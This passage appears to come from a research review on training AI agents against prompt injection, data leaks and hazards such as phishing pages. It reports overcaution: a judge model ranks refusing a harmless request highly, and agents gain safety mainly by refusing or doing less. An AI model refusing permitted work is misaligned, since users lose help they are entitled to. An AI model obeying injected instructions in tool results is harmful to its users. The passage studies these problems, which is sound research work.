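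One of the researchers' examples suggests how such a habit could develop. A user makes a harmless request for a summary of research on sound therapy. The best attempt finds a research file and summarises it. GPT-4o ranks a refusal second, above two attempts that give general information with suitable warnings, despite instructions that agents should not refuse harmless tasks. Training on this ranking would reinforce the refusal.

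Agarwal and colleagues also compared pairwise judgments with separate scores for each attempt, using Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks in the user's prompt succeeded 51% of the time with separate scores and 42% with pairwise judgments. For attacks in tool results, the rates were 44% and 33%. This supports comparing attempts with each other. A judge that scores them separately may miss the difference between an agent that refuses at once and one that stops after opening a private file. Both versions used the agent's own attempts, so the experiment did not test whether another model's failures would have worked as well.

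On a separate privacy benchmark, Phi-4 leaked private information in 32% of runs after training, down from 38%. But its helpfulness also fell, from 0.87 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The leak rate adjusted for helpfulness barely changed, from 42% to 41%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the model doing less. Qwen2.5-7B's adjusted leak rate fell further, from 48% to 37%, while its helpfulness rose slightly.

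### Training on safe examples alone

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) improved an agent's safety without using unsafe trajectories as rejected examples. Their agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, operates a desktop computer. They added fake dialogs, phishing pages, malicious notes and other hazards to ordinary tasks. A program checked for unsafe actions after every step, and the researchers discarded any trajectory that triggered a hazard, even if the agent later undid the damage.

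The researchers fine-tuned the agent on 2,199 successful trajectories that the stronger Qwen3.7-Plus produced on ordinary tasks; 460 trajectories in which an agent avoided a hazard and finished the task; and 81 refusals that they selected by hand. The table compares different mixtures of these examples on OSWorld's ordinary computer tasks and on OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which a harmless instruction can lead to harm.

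| Training examples | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Most of the improvement in safety came from 81 refusals, so an agent can learn to avoid many attacks without training on any unsafe errors. Examples of ordinary competence barely helped. Demonstrations of safe ways around a hazard also barely helped when used without refusals.

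However, OS-BLIND counts an attack as avoided whenever the harm doesn't happen, whether the agent finished the task safely, refused it, or got stuck. Since the user's instructions in OS-BLIND are harmless and the gain came mostly from refusals, the agent may have abandoned many tasks it could have completed safely. The OSWorld scores show that it did not refuse everything, but OSWorld doesn't contain the same hazards. A better test would count the OS-BLIND tasks the agent completes safely.

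Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve ordinary task performance, with no reward for safety. OSWorld completion rose to 54.2%, while the share of attacks avoided fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, which amounts to six more successful attacks. This small drop came after at most 100 rounds of updates, and longer training on task success might bring back more of the old errors.

### Old failures and new tasks

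An agent can also learn to repair particular failures without learning to avoid similar ones. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of tasks the agents had already failed three times. After each failure, the agents updated a written memory, a set of skills or the instructions that guided their work. They could not learn from their successes, and nobody told them which attempts had failed or why.

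The agents later solved some of the tasks they had failed, but usually improved little or got worse on new ones. For example, when one agent retried the tasks it had failed in a copy of Reddit, it solved 11% of them, but its score on 27 new tasks there fell from 15 to 13. There were exceptions, such as an agent in the simulated web shop that raised its average score on new tasks from 21.6 to 32.2 out of 100.

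Part of the problem was that the agents often misunderstood their failures. In 25% to 53% of the updates that people checked, depending on the agent and the benchmark, the agent had blamed the wrong cause. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had verified by hand, the agents fixed slightly more of their old failures but, in four of five tests, did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. The lessons were often too closely tied to the original task. Learning from successful attempts helped the agents much more on new tasks than being told how they had failed.

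The study is only a caution for preference training, because the model's weights never changed, the failures were ordinary mistakes rather than unsafe actions, and a preference pair always includes a chosen action alongside the failure. FATE also gives the agent verified repairs, and it improved results on tasks outside its training set. Still, the same thing could happen to an email assistant that learns to reject one leak to one supplier. Developers would have to test it with new senders, files and tools to find out, including cases in which the user does want a file forwarded.
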